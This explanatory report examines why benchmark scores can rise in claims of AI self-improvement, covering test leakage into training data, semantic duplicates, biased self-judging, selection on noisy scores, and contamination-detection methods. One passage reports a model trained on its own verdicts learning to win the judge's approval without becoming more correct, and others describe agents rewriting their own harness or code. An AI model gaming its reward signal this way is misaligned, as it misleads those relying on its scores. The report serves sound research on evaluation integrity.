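# Benchmark contamination and synthetic data in claims of AI self-improvement

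## What a self-improvement claim says and how a score can mislead

Self-improvement means that an AI system does some of the work that makes it better. It may write its own training data, mark its own answers, or edit the code it runs in. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process that runs without ongoing human annotation or correction and repeats, with each round building on the output of earlier ones. Under this definition, the process may still rely on a stronger teacher model or an automatic checker, as long as nobody has to step in once it is running.

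Developers usually support a claim of self-improvement by showing that the system scores higher after the process than before it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The system may now be able to do something new, but a score can also rise when ability hasn't changed.

Today's systems can do part of this work. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 research tasks from AI development. Each task came with a working baseline to improve on, and submissions were scored on a hidden test. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score.

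### Training and testing

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it is likely to produce next. Training adjusts the weights, usually in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model questions with good answers, and it learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. AI agents have so far helped least with pretraining. On the pretraining tasks of RSI Bench, no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average.

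A test measures ability only if the model has not trained on the questions. Developers therefore try to keep test questions out of the training data, a rule called train/test separation. It guards against memorisation, where a model reproduces a stored answer instead of working one out.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately pretrained small models, with up to 344 million weights, on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores rose sharply to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers and logic, accuracy fell back to almost zero.

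A model's answers are partly random, so it can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the test. A model that solves a problem in three tries out of ten has a pass@1 of 30% on that problem.

### The loop

Most self-improvement methods run through the same four steps:

1. A model produces something: training examples, answers to problems, or program code.
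2. A filter or a judge picks some of it.
3. The system trains on what the filter picked or, if it is code, keeps it.
4. A benchmark runs again, and the next round begins.

What a self-improvement claim means depends a lot on how the training loop filters the model's answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes loops that keep an answer when its final result matches a known solution, loops that keep the answer most samples agree on, and loops in which the model itself judges the answers.

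*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives an example of a loop that changes weights. One language model plays two roles. As bug-injector, it receives a codebase and plants a bug in it, together with tests that expose the bug. Running the code confirms that the bug is real and reproducible. As solver, the same model tries to fix the bug, and the tests show whether it succeeded. Reinforcement learning then updates one set of weights on the results of both roles.

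*Socratic-SWE* (2026) reports that three rounds of this method added 4.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. The paper's own loop added 7.8 points from the same starting point and reached 50.4%. A third loop, which used majority vote as its reward, improved slightly after one round and then fell to 0.8 points below the starting agent.

Other loops leave the weights alone and change the scaffold, or harness, which is the code that gives the model its tasks, runs its tools and manages its memory. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had its model M2.7 improve a programming scaffold. M2.7 analyzed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the code, ran the evaluations, compared the results, and kept or reverted the change. It repeated this for over 100 rounds with no human involved. It found better sampling settings and added a check for agents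 stuck in a loop, among other changes. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its own evaluation sets, and Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that this is an internal measurement. MiniMax also does not say whether M2.7 used the same sets to decide which changes to keep.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), the agent edits its own code, and the system archives earlier versions from which new ones can branch. Code changes alone can shift a score substantially. *RSI-Env* (2026) reports a run in which an agent rewrote its harness but kept the same weights, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 65.2% to 73.2%. In the same run, its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 77.2%.

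A higher final score supports, at most, a claim about the product, namely that the resulting system is better than the original. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates this from claims about the process, which need their own evidence. A process claim might be that a second run of the loop would bring the same gain, or that the system has become better at making improvements. Anthropic made a process claim in September 2026 when it said that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, as reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). No benchmark score could confirm or refute that claim.

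### Why a score rises

Any rise in a benchmark score has five possible explanations: new ability, sharpening, leaked test material, a biased judge, and the selection of lucky results. Several can apply to the same system at once.

A system gains new ability when it can solve problems that were previously out of its reach. Sharpening makes it more likely to find answers it could already reach with enough samples. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a loop that does this as surfacing "reachable-but-rare programs, not new ones". New ability and sharpening both raise pass@1 and benefit users, but they have different implications for how far the loop can go.

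Contamination, or leakage, occurs when a model has seen test questions and answers, or their equivalents, in training or can look them up during the test. The score alone doesn't show whether this has happened. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) observes that leaderboards publish only the model and its score, which leaves capability and leakage "observationally equivalent".

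Every self-improvement loop uses a development signal, a score or judgement, to decide what to keep. If that signal comes from a biased judge, the system can learn to score higher without getting better at the task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small open model answer GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training on those verdicts raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%.

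The conditions were harsh, since Zhou held accuracy down by preventing the models from writing out their reasoning. When the models could reason, the gap between the grader's verdicts and actual correctness shrank to roughly 9 to 13 points. Fresh questions do not remove this problem if the benchmark's grader is another model with the same weakness. A full audit removes it by using tasks and a grader that played no part in the loop's choices.

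Luck can raise a loop's score because scores are noisy and the loop keeps changes that score higher. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 tasks with probability one half, so its score averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A loop then tries 99 changes, none of which has any effect, and accepts a change whenever it beats the current score. Formulas that Chen and colleagues derive for this case imply that the loop will accept about four changes on average and that the final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, above the first, even though the expected gain on an audit is zero.

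The derivation assumes that the errors of successive candidates are independent. In real loops they are correlated, and Chen and colleagues offer the result as a reference point, not a bound. Still, MiniMax's experiment ran for about 100 rounds, so it matters whether the 30% was measured on the same evaluation sets used to choose the changes. Small tests are especially vulnerable. In the harness run from *RSI-Env*, the score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with thirty problems, rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem.

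### How leaked questions mix into a score

Simple arithmetic shows what leakage does to a score. Let *f* be the share of the test that leaked, *m* the accuracy on the leaked questions and *g* the accuracy on the rest. Then

score = *f*·*m* + (1 − *f*)·*g*

Suppose a fifth of a test's questions have leaked (*f* = 0.2) and a model gets half of the others right (*g* = 0.5). The model has only partly memorised the leaked questions (*m* = 0.6), so it scores 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 52%. If a self-improvement loop then raises *m* to 1.0 without changing *g*, the score rises to 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The model gains eight points, about as many as *Socratic-SWE* gained in three rounds, without getting better at any question it has not memorised.

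The formula can also be applied in reverse to real data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let base models keep writing after they had answered a test question. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, with their answer options and correct answers. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, this exposed 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a larger set of questions like those in GPQA Diamond. The model scored 59.15% on the whole test, and 32.81% when the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong.

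The difference, 26.34 points, is *f*·*m*, so *m* is about 76%. The remaining 32.81 points are (1 − *f*)·*g*, so *g* is about 50%. If the model had done no better on the leaked questions than on the others, it would have scored about 50%, so the leak would account for about nine points. That estimate looks reasonable because three other base models scored between 47.5% and 50.9%, and the same probe drew no complete GPQA-Main question with its answer from any of them.

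A large leak need not inflate a score by much. The excess over *g* is *f*·(*m* − *g*), which depends on how much the leak helps as well as on the share of questions leaked. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the probe found that 85.4% of the test had leaked to the same model. But *m* is about 99% and *g* about 97%, so the excess is little more than one point. Perhaps the model would have answered nearly everything correctly without the leak. Or the other questions may have leaked too, and the probe missed them. Qin and colleagues leave that possibility open, since failing to find a leak does not prove that the training data were clean.

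The formula's main limit is that it treats *m* as one number, although memorisation varies from question to question. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, memorisation depended on how many copies of the test the model had seen, the length of the solution, and the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters each answer. For their largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on problems with short solutions and by about 100% on those with 400-token solutions (a token is a word or part of one). The same leak can therefore give a different *m* under different test settings.

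Leaked questions may also be harder or easier than the rest, and then *g* is a poor guide to what the model would have scored on a clean test. Suppose that the leaked fifth in the example above consists of hard questions, of which the model could honestly solve only 10%. Its clean score would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 42%, yet someone who simply dropped the leaked questions would report 50%. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, deal with this by working question by question. Their combined estimate is the average, over all questions, of

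*p*·*q* + (1 − *p*)·*y*

where *p* is the estimated probability that the question leaked, *q* the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak, and *y* is 1 if the model did answer it correctly and 0 if not. A question that almost certainly did not leak counts as the model answered it. For one that almost certainly did, the estimate *q* takes the place of the answer. The correction is only as good as the two estimates, and *q* is the harder one to get: in their tests, predicting it took far more data than predicting *p*.

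Contamination can also affect *g*. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. It stayed flat on a separate benchmark of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 already scored near chance there before the training. Such training raises *g* in the formula, just as a gain in general reasoning would, even if the model has learned only how to solve this benchmark's kind of puzzle.

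## How test questions reach training data and how much they raise scores

Test questions usually get into training data by accident. Benchmark authors publish their questions online so that others can use them, and AI developers collect training text from the web.

### From the web into the training data

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of internet text and searched it for test items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it dirty if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the text. In DCLM-baseline, a pretraining collection drawn from a decade of web crawls, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, were dirty. They then used a language model to sort the dirty items from all the benchmarks. For 82.6% of those in DCLM-baseline, the model found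 the question and the correct answer together, as in the benchmark.

Their highest figure was 40.1%, for the reading-comprehension test SQuAD. For such tests they searched only for the passage, not for the questions about it, and SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia. A model could have read a passage without seeing any of its questions, so the figure is weaker evidence of contamination than it appears.

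Xu and colleagues traced some of the matches to their origins. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web, as with the AIME competition problems. Online quizzes and newer benchmarks reuse questions from older benchmarks, and blogs and papers quote questions as examples. Sometimes a question happens to match text that was already online. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds discussion forums and derivative datasets, and warns that even questions from a benchmark with restricted access can reach training data indirectly, for instance when a model is trained on another model's outputs.

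New benchmarks start out uncontaminated, but their questions tend to appear in web crawls over time. Xu and colleagues found no AIME 2024 problems in the two older collections they searched, but found three of the thirty in a crawl from January 2025. The share of a benchmark that appears varies a lot between crawls (5.5% of GSM8K in one and 0.8% in the next), so a developer who combines many crawls will probably pick up more of a test than any single crawl contains.

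Searches of web crawls can badly understate a leak when test material also reaches training data by another route. The January 2025 crawl contained the text of only one of 500 SWE-bench tasks, but many model developers train on the public code repositories that the tasks come from, and later versions of the code contain the fixes.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 used 15 turns per task to try to draw remembered details out of three models. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames. OpenAI found that all the models it tested could do something similar for some tasks, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

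OpenAI's examples vary in strength. GPT-5.2 recalled a fix after a hint that the login code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", but a good programmer could guess most of the answer from that hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that the fix had deleted, which suggests that it had trained on the repository but not that it had seen the benchmark. Training on the repository may be enough to help on a test of bug fixing. In another task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which release had introduced it. OpenAI does not estimate how many points such recall adds.

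OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probe found rarer and milder cases of contamination. SWE-bench Pro also draws partly on public repositories. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Test questions can also leak into training data after pretraining, when developers assemble problem sets for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so outsiders can check it for leaks. Spiesberger and colleagues found that its reinforcement learning set contains exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles. The developers' reported score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% before the reinforcement learning stage to 32.9% after it.

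Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies likely explain the rise. If the copies explain all of it, accuracy on the copied half rose by about nine points. However, the stage also trained the model on other problems, and the team did not rerun it without the puzzles.

### What exact copies do

Schaeffer and colleagues trained models from scratch to isolate the effect of exact copies of the MATH test set in training data. The models had 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million weights, and each was trained on 20 tokens of text per weight. For each size, they varied the number of copies of the 5,000-problem test set and removed web text to make room, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

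As the previous section reported, scores barely moved with ten copies or fewer. The loss moved much sooner. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, here in the benchmark's own solutions, and lower is better. For each number of copies *R*, the researchers fitted a curve to the loss *L* as the training compute *C* grows:

*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) · *C*^(−*α*(*R*))

The second term shrinks as compute grows. *E*(*R*) is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain however long training went on. It was 3.594 without any copies of the test and 0.0347 with 316 copies. A loss of 3.594 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 3%, and a loss of 0.0347 means about 97%. A single copy took almost all the models below 3.594, the lowest loss that the fitted curve allows for unlimited training on clean text.

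The result shows that a model retains traces of a test after very little exposure, long before they raise its score. The models trained on one copy still solved essentially none of the problems. Nor is 3.594 a limit on what a model can learn without training on the test, because the curve for clean text extrapolates from five very small models trained on general web pages.

One copy of the test also made up a far larger share of the training data than it would in a modern training run. At about 1.4 million tokens, it was one part in 5,000 of the largest model's training text. In the 22-trillion-token corpus used to train most of the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), it would be one part in 16 million. Nobody has settled whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the share could explain why their result conflicts with the earlier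 claim that memorisation from a single exposure is an illusion.

Experiments with further training suggest that the effect of contamination depends on the share of the training data made up of copies of the test. When models trained for up to 16 times as long on fresh text, the clean ones got better at predicting the test solutions, while the heavily contaminated ones got worse because the new text diluted the copies.

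Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems also had opposite effects. It lowered the loss on the test for models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more. Yet the loss on altered problems, which no model had met before, fell in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics and forgetting the stored solutions at the same time, and the forgetting weighed more. A self-improvement loop that starts from a contaminated model could therefore lower its benchmark score while making the model better. (Reinforcement learning can affect old leaks differently.)

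Sampling temperature matters because a model has to reproduce a memorised solution token by token. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce a 15-token solution 86% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it reproduces the whole solution.

In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer. With 1,000 copies, scores fell by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models. Only very heavy repetition protects long solutions, because the model's confidence then grows over the course of the solution faster than the risk of an error accumulates.

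### The same task in other words

In the cases so far, the training data contained the test word for word. A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but a model that learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the test item.

One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems for beginners, is to write "a function to find the volume of a sphere". In Olmo 3's pretraining data, Spiesberger and colleagues found `VolSphere`, a function in a C-like language that returns `(4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3)`. The two have almost no text in common, but a model that has learned `VolSphere` has all it needs to solve the MBPP task. The formula is wrong as written in the training data, because dividing the integer 4 by 3 in C gives 1, but it passes in Python, where 4/3 is about 1.33.

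Other pairs are less similar. Another MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching task in the fine-tuning data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If every 0 counts as +1 and every 1 as −1, the first task becomes a case of the second. In 11000010001, the best stretch is 00001000, which has seven 0s and one 1, a difference of 6.

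Many such duplicates were not copied from the benchmark. For example, one match for an MBPP task about reversing the vowels in a word is a Java program dated 2018, three years before MBPP appeared. Its author had apparently posted a solution to a well-known practice exercise.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates of test problems in 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each test problem, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged a sample of the closest 0.1% of training texts. They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP task and for 78% of the problems in a benchmark from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The single closest match was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP tasks but only 28% of CodeForces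 problems, so checking only that match would have missed duplicates for many CodeForces problems.

The figures are low in the sense that the judge missed duplicates more often than it wrongly flagged them, compared with human labels, and the search left out 99% of the pretraining data. But they use a broad definition of a duplicate. The judge's final instruction was to decide whether the training problem provides "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of the test problem. The researchers found that 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements and shared only the algorithm. Near-verbatim copies and paraphrases made up about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs.

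Programming contests test, in large part, whether contestants can recognise that a familiar algorithm solves an unfamiliar problem. A student who learned to do this by practising on similar problems would get full credit. The 78% is better read as the share of the benchmark for which the training data contain useful practice than as the share that leaked.

Standard filters tend to miss such duplicates. Most look for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and remove training texts that share one with a test item. A text that puts the same task in other words may share none. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data, and Spiesberger and colleagues still found these duplicates in it. The methods that developers disclose nearly all compare wording:

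| Model | Disclosed method for removing test items |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | n-grams of 13 |
| GPT-4 | substring match |
| Qwen | n-grams of 13 |
| Qwen 2.5-Math | n-grams of 13 |
| Llama 3 | exact match |
| DeepSeek-R1 | n-grams of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | n-grams, and a semantic method without details |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | exact match, substring match, n-grams of 20 |
| Olmo 3 | n-grams of 13, with further checks only where these match |

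Searches that allow for changed words catch some contamination that exact search misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents one such search tool, lists 36 benchmark items that the tool flagged and exact search did not. On inspection, many of the matches were the same question reworded, but at least one only shared a template.

### Shallow generalisation

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, as described earlier, and did the same with ZebraLogic and MBPP. The MuSR questions were murder mysteries, which a program writes from a tree of facts about each suspect. The researchers could make duplicates by having a model write a new story from the same tree, or by also changing facts that do not affect the answer. As a control, they tested a related benchmark each time: TrueDetective for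 MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the most heavily altered stories as the MuSR duplicates and plain paraphrases as the ZebraLogic duplicates.

| Benchmark | Copies | Before | Copied half | Other half | Control, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | reworded | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
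| ZebraLogic | exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for the pattern on MuSR, where the model improves on questions it has never seen, but only if they come from the same benchmark. This matters for self-improvement claims because developers often hold back part of a benchmark to check for memorisation. The model would have passed that check on MuSR, because it did equally well on the half it had seen and the half it had not.

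This result differs from the MATH experiment, where rewording the problems eliminated the gain. The models in that experiment could solve almost no mathematics problems, so they could only copy what they had seen in training. Olmo 3 already solved two thirds of the mysteries, and it trained on full reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Part of the gain probably comes from imitating that reasoning. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning, accuracy rose to about 82% instead of about 86%.

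The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly raised accuracy, even on the half of the benchmark they were based on, and training on puzzles with new categories, shuffled clues and new wording lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. Olmo 3 had also already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, so the "unseen" half wasn't really unseen. On MBPP, training on exact copies mostly improved scores on those same tasks, as one would expect from memorisation. Training on reworded tasks raised HumanEval scores by 11.7 points, more than it raised MBPP scores. That looks like a broader improvement at writing short Python programs, although HumanEval may be so similar to MBPP that it hardly counts as a different test.

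ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice at grid puzzles to help with those. The claim that gains do not extend beyond a benchmark therefore rests mainly on MuSR, which the researchers concede is a weak control because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it. A better control would require the same skill as the benchmark and be one the model can partly solve. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) inserts five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into training data and uses one such control, GSM-Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions.

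### Training at a realistic dose

In those experiments the model saw little except duplicates. To estimate what happens in ordinary training, Spiesberger and colleagues first calculated how often duplicates occur naturally. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to each test item were true duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. The team then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 replaced by reworded mysteries, four for each of 125 MuSR items.

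After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was higher than after clean training by 11.4 points for Olmo-3-7B, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Training on exact copies helped the two Qwen models about as much on these unseen items but did not help Olmo. The Olmo result is the least certain, because there was no gain halfway through training and part of the final gap arose from a drop in the clean model's accuracy from 57.4% to 51.0%.

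The "realistic" rate also needs qualifying because it comes from MBPP, whose tasks are so common that duplicates are widespread, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Taken literally, 4 in 10,000 for each of MBPP's 257 test tasks would mean that about a tenth of all training texts duplicate one of them, unless many texts match several tasks. That is hard to believe for web pages in general, but less so for fine-tuning data full of programming exercises. The models also trained on the data ten times, so they processed 40 versions of each copied mystery, counting repeats.

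The estimate may be too low in another respect, because Olmo 3's pretraining data contain relatively few deliberate rewordings, while some developers now use models to rewrite text on a large scale. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic.

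## How contamination is detected and where detection fails

How well someone can check a model for leaked test questions depends on what they can access. A developer can search the training data. Outside researchers can sometimes obtain the probability that a model assigns to each token of a text. Users of a closed model usually get only its answers.

### Searching the training data

The simplest method is n-gram filtering, which searches the training data for runs of words, often 13 long, that also appear in the test. Shorter runs would flag stock phrases unrelated to the test, while longer runs miss more altered copies. Even a 13-word filter misses a copy with every tenth word changed, because it has no run of 13 words in common with the original. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers search only for the benchmarks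 they have selected, and that filters can fail because of bugs, as happened with GPT-3.

Reworded questions mostly get past such filters, so another method compares meanings. An embedding search ranks training texts by their cosine similarity to a test item, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips to embed 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text. For MuSR, where they found no duplicates, the closest match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

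The search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, so it is weaker evidence about pretraining than about the later stages. If the sample was random, it would have had a 37% chance of containing none of a hundred duplicates scattered through the pretraining data.

### Reading token probabilities

Without the training data, an auditor can look for its traces in the model. Training raises the probability of the texts a model trains on, so an unusually probable text may have been one of them. But some texts are simply easy to predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at the least likely tokens. A new text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and a text from the training data should contain fewer. Their score is the average log probability of the *k*% least likely tokens:

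Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

The sum covers only those *E* tokens, and each probability depends on the tokens that come before. With *k* = 20, the value Shi and colleagues chose, a ten-token sentence has two such tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4, and the sentence is more likely to have come from the training data.

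Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues used a test set called WikiMIA, which has 394 Wikipedia event articles created before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 created after the start of 2023, which they could not have. Min-K% averaged 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for the best older method, which uses the average probability of the whole text.

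The two halves of WikiMIA differ in age as well as in whether the models had seen them. A model may give a low probability to an article about a 2023 event because the event is new to it, regardless of which articles it trained on. The results hint at this, because the AUC hardly changed when ChatGPT reworded the articles (from 0.74 to 0.73 for LLaMA-30B, for example), although rewording should disrupt memorised text. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that Min-K% does get worse on paraphrases. WikiMIA is still in use, and *Gap-K%* (2026) tests a successor to Min-K% on it.

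Wei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using models whose developers had randomly chosen which test questions to plant in the training text and how often. On MMLU, Min-K% was barely better than chance at detecting questions planted once (AUC 0.55), but it worked when questions were repeated heavily, with an AUC of 0.77 for those planted 16 times and 1.00 for those planted at least 64 times.

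*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% Prob also tends to flag unseen text as training data when the text consists of common words. A variant called Min-K%++ normalises the token probabilities, but it needs the probability of every possible next token, which isn't available for closed models.

### The order of the questions

Min-K% comes with no known rate of false alarms. Oren and colleagues designed a test that has one. A benchmark file lists its questions in a fixed order, which usually carries no information. A model that never trained on the file should therefore find the published order no more likely than any other, while a model that has memorised parts of the file should favour it. The auditor computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in *m* random orders. Then

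*p* = (1 + number of shuffled orders more likely than the published one) / (*m* + 1)

Suppose the auditor tries 99 shuffles. If none beats the published order, *p* is 0.01, and if 30 do, it is 0.31. With a clean model, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so a *p* of 0.01 comes up by chance in one audit in a hundred.

This version cannot give a *p*-value below 1/(*m* + 1), so Oren and colleagues also cut the file into blocks, usually 50, and shuffled the questions within each. For each block, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

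Researchers tried this detection test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters after planting ten test sets in its training text. For a 1,000-question set planted ten times, the *p*-value was 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The test missed all three sets planted only once, with *p*-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then audited four public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest *p*-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions, and they warn that this is at the edge of significance given how many tests they ran. They also found that the order of examples in a benchmark is not always arbitrary. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files on at least one of two models that could not have trained on them, so the researchers excluded those files.

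When the order of a benchmark's questions is arbitrary, a very small *p* is strong evidence that a model trained on the benchmark file. But the test detects only copies that keep the order. It is unlikely to detect questions that enter the training data one at a time, as paraphrases or inside a synthetic dataset, which is how a self-improvement loop would most likely pick them up.

### The effect of an extra example

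A newer method, CoDeC, measures how a model's predictions change when another item from the same benchmark comes first. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute the average log probability of the tokens in one benchmark item.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of it, and compute the average for the original item again.
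3. Record whether the average fell.
4. Repeat this for every item. The score is the percentage of items for which it fell.

An extra item from a benchmark usually improves a model's predictions if the benchmark is new to the model, because the item shows the benchmark's format and vocabulary. A model that has already trained on the benchmark has little left to learn from the item, which may even interfere with its recall of the memorised text.

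Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for a method that adjusts for how easily a text compresses. They treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, though some reached 60%.

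CoDeC did much worse in an independent test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested it on the Pile, a public training collection that comes with a held-out test portion from the same sources. The test covered both portions of four sources, with four sizes of model. CoDeC flagged all 32 combinations as trained on, including the 16 that used held-out text.

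The two results are compatible. The unseen data in the first study were recent benchmarks, news and websites, so a detector could do well by recognising the kind of text. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. When they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the score also rose for MMLU questions the model had not seen.

This makes CoDeC unsuitable for proving that test questions leaked. It may still be useful for judging a self-improvement claim, because practice on a benchmark's style can also raise a score. For example, a search for memorised questions would have missed Olmo 3's gain on the unseen half of MuSR. But CoDeC can't distinguish practice on leaked questions from practice on the training sets that many benchmarks publish for that purpose.

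Zarzecki and colleagues also tested LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several weak signals over a whole benchmark and compares the result with a reference set that the model was not trained on. It was right in 28 of the 32 cases, and all four misses were on web text that the models had trained on. But it gives false alarms when the reference set differs in kind from the benchmark. A version that generates its own reference set was right in only 12 cases. Across all their experiments, which covered 25 models, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 evaluations.

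### Leaks introduced or hidden by reinforcement learning

Likelihood methods work because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning make the texts a model is trained on more likely under that model. Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers the model generates, so training on a leaked question can change how the model answers without making the question or its published solution more likely.

In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2025), Tao, Wang and colleagues planted problems from two years of the AIME competition and two kinds of logic puzzle in the reinforcement learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models. They then applied the detection method Min-K% to the models' answers. Its average AUC was 0.49 on one model and 0.42 on the other, no better than chance.

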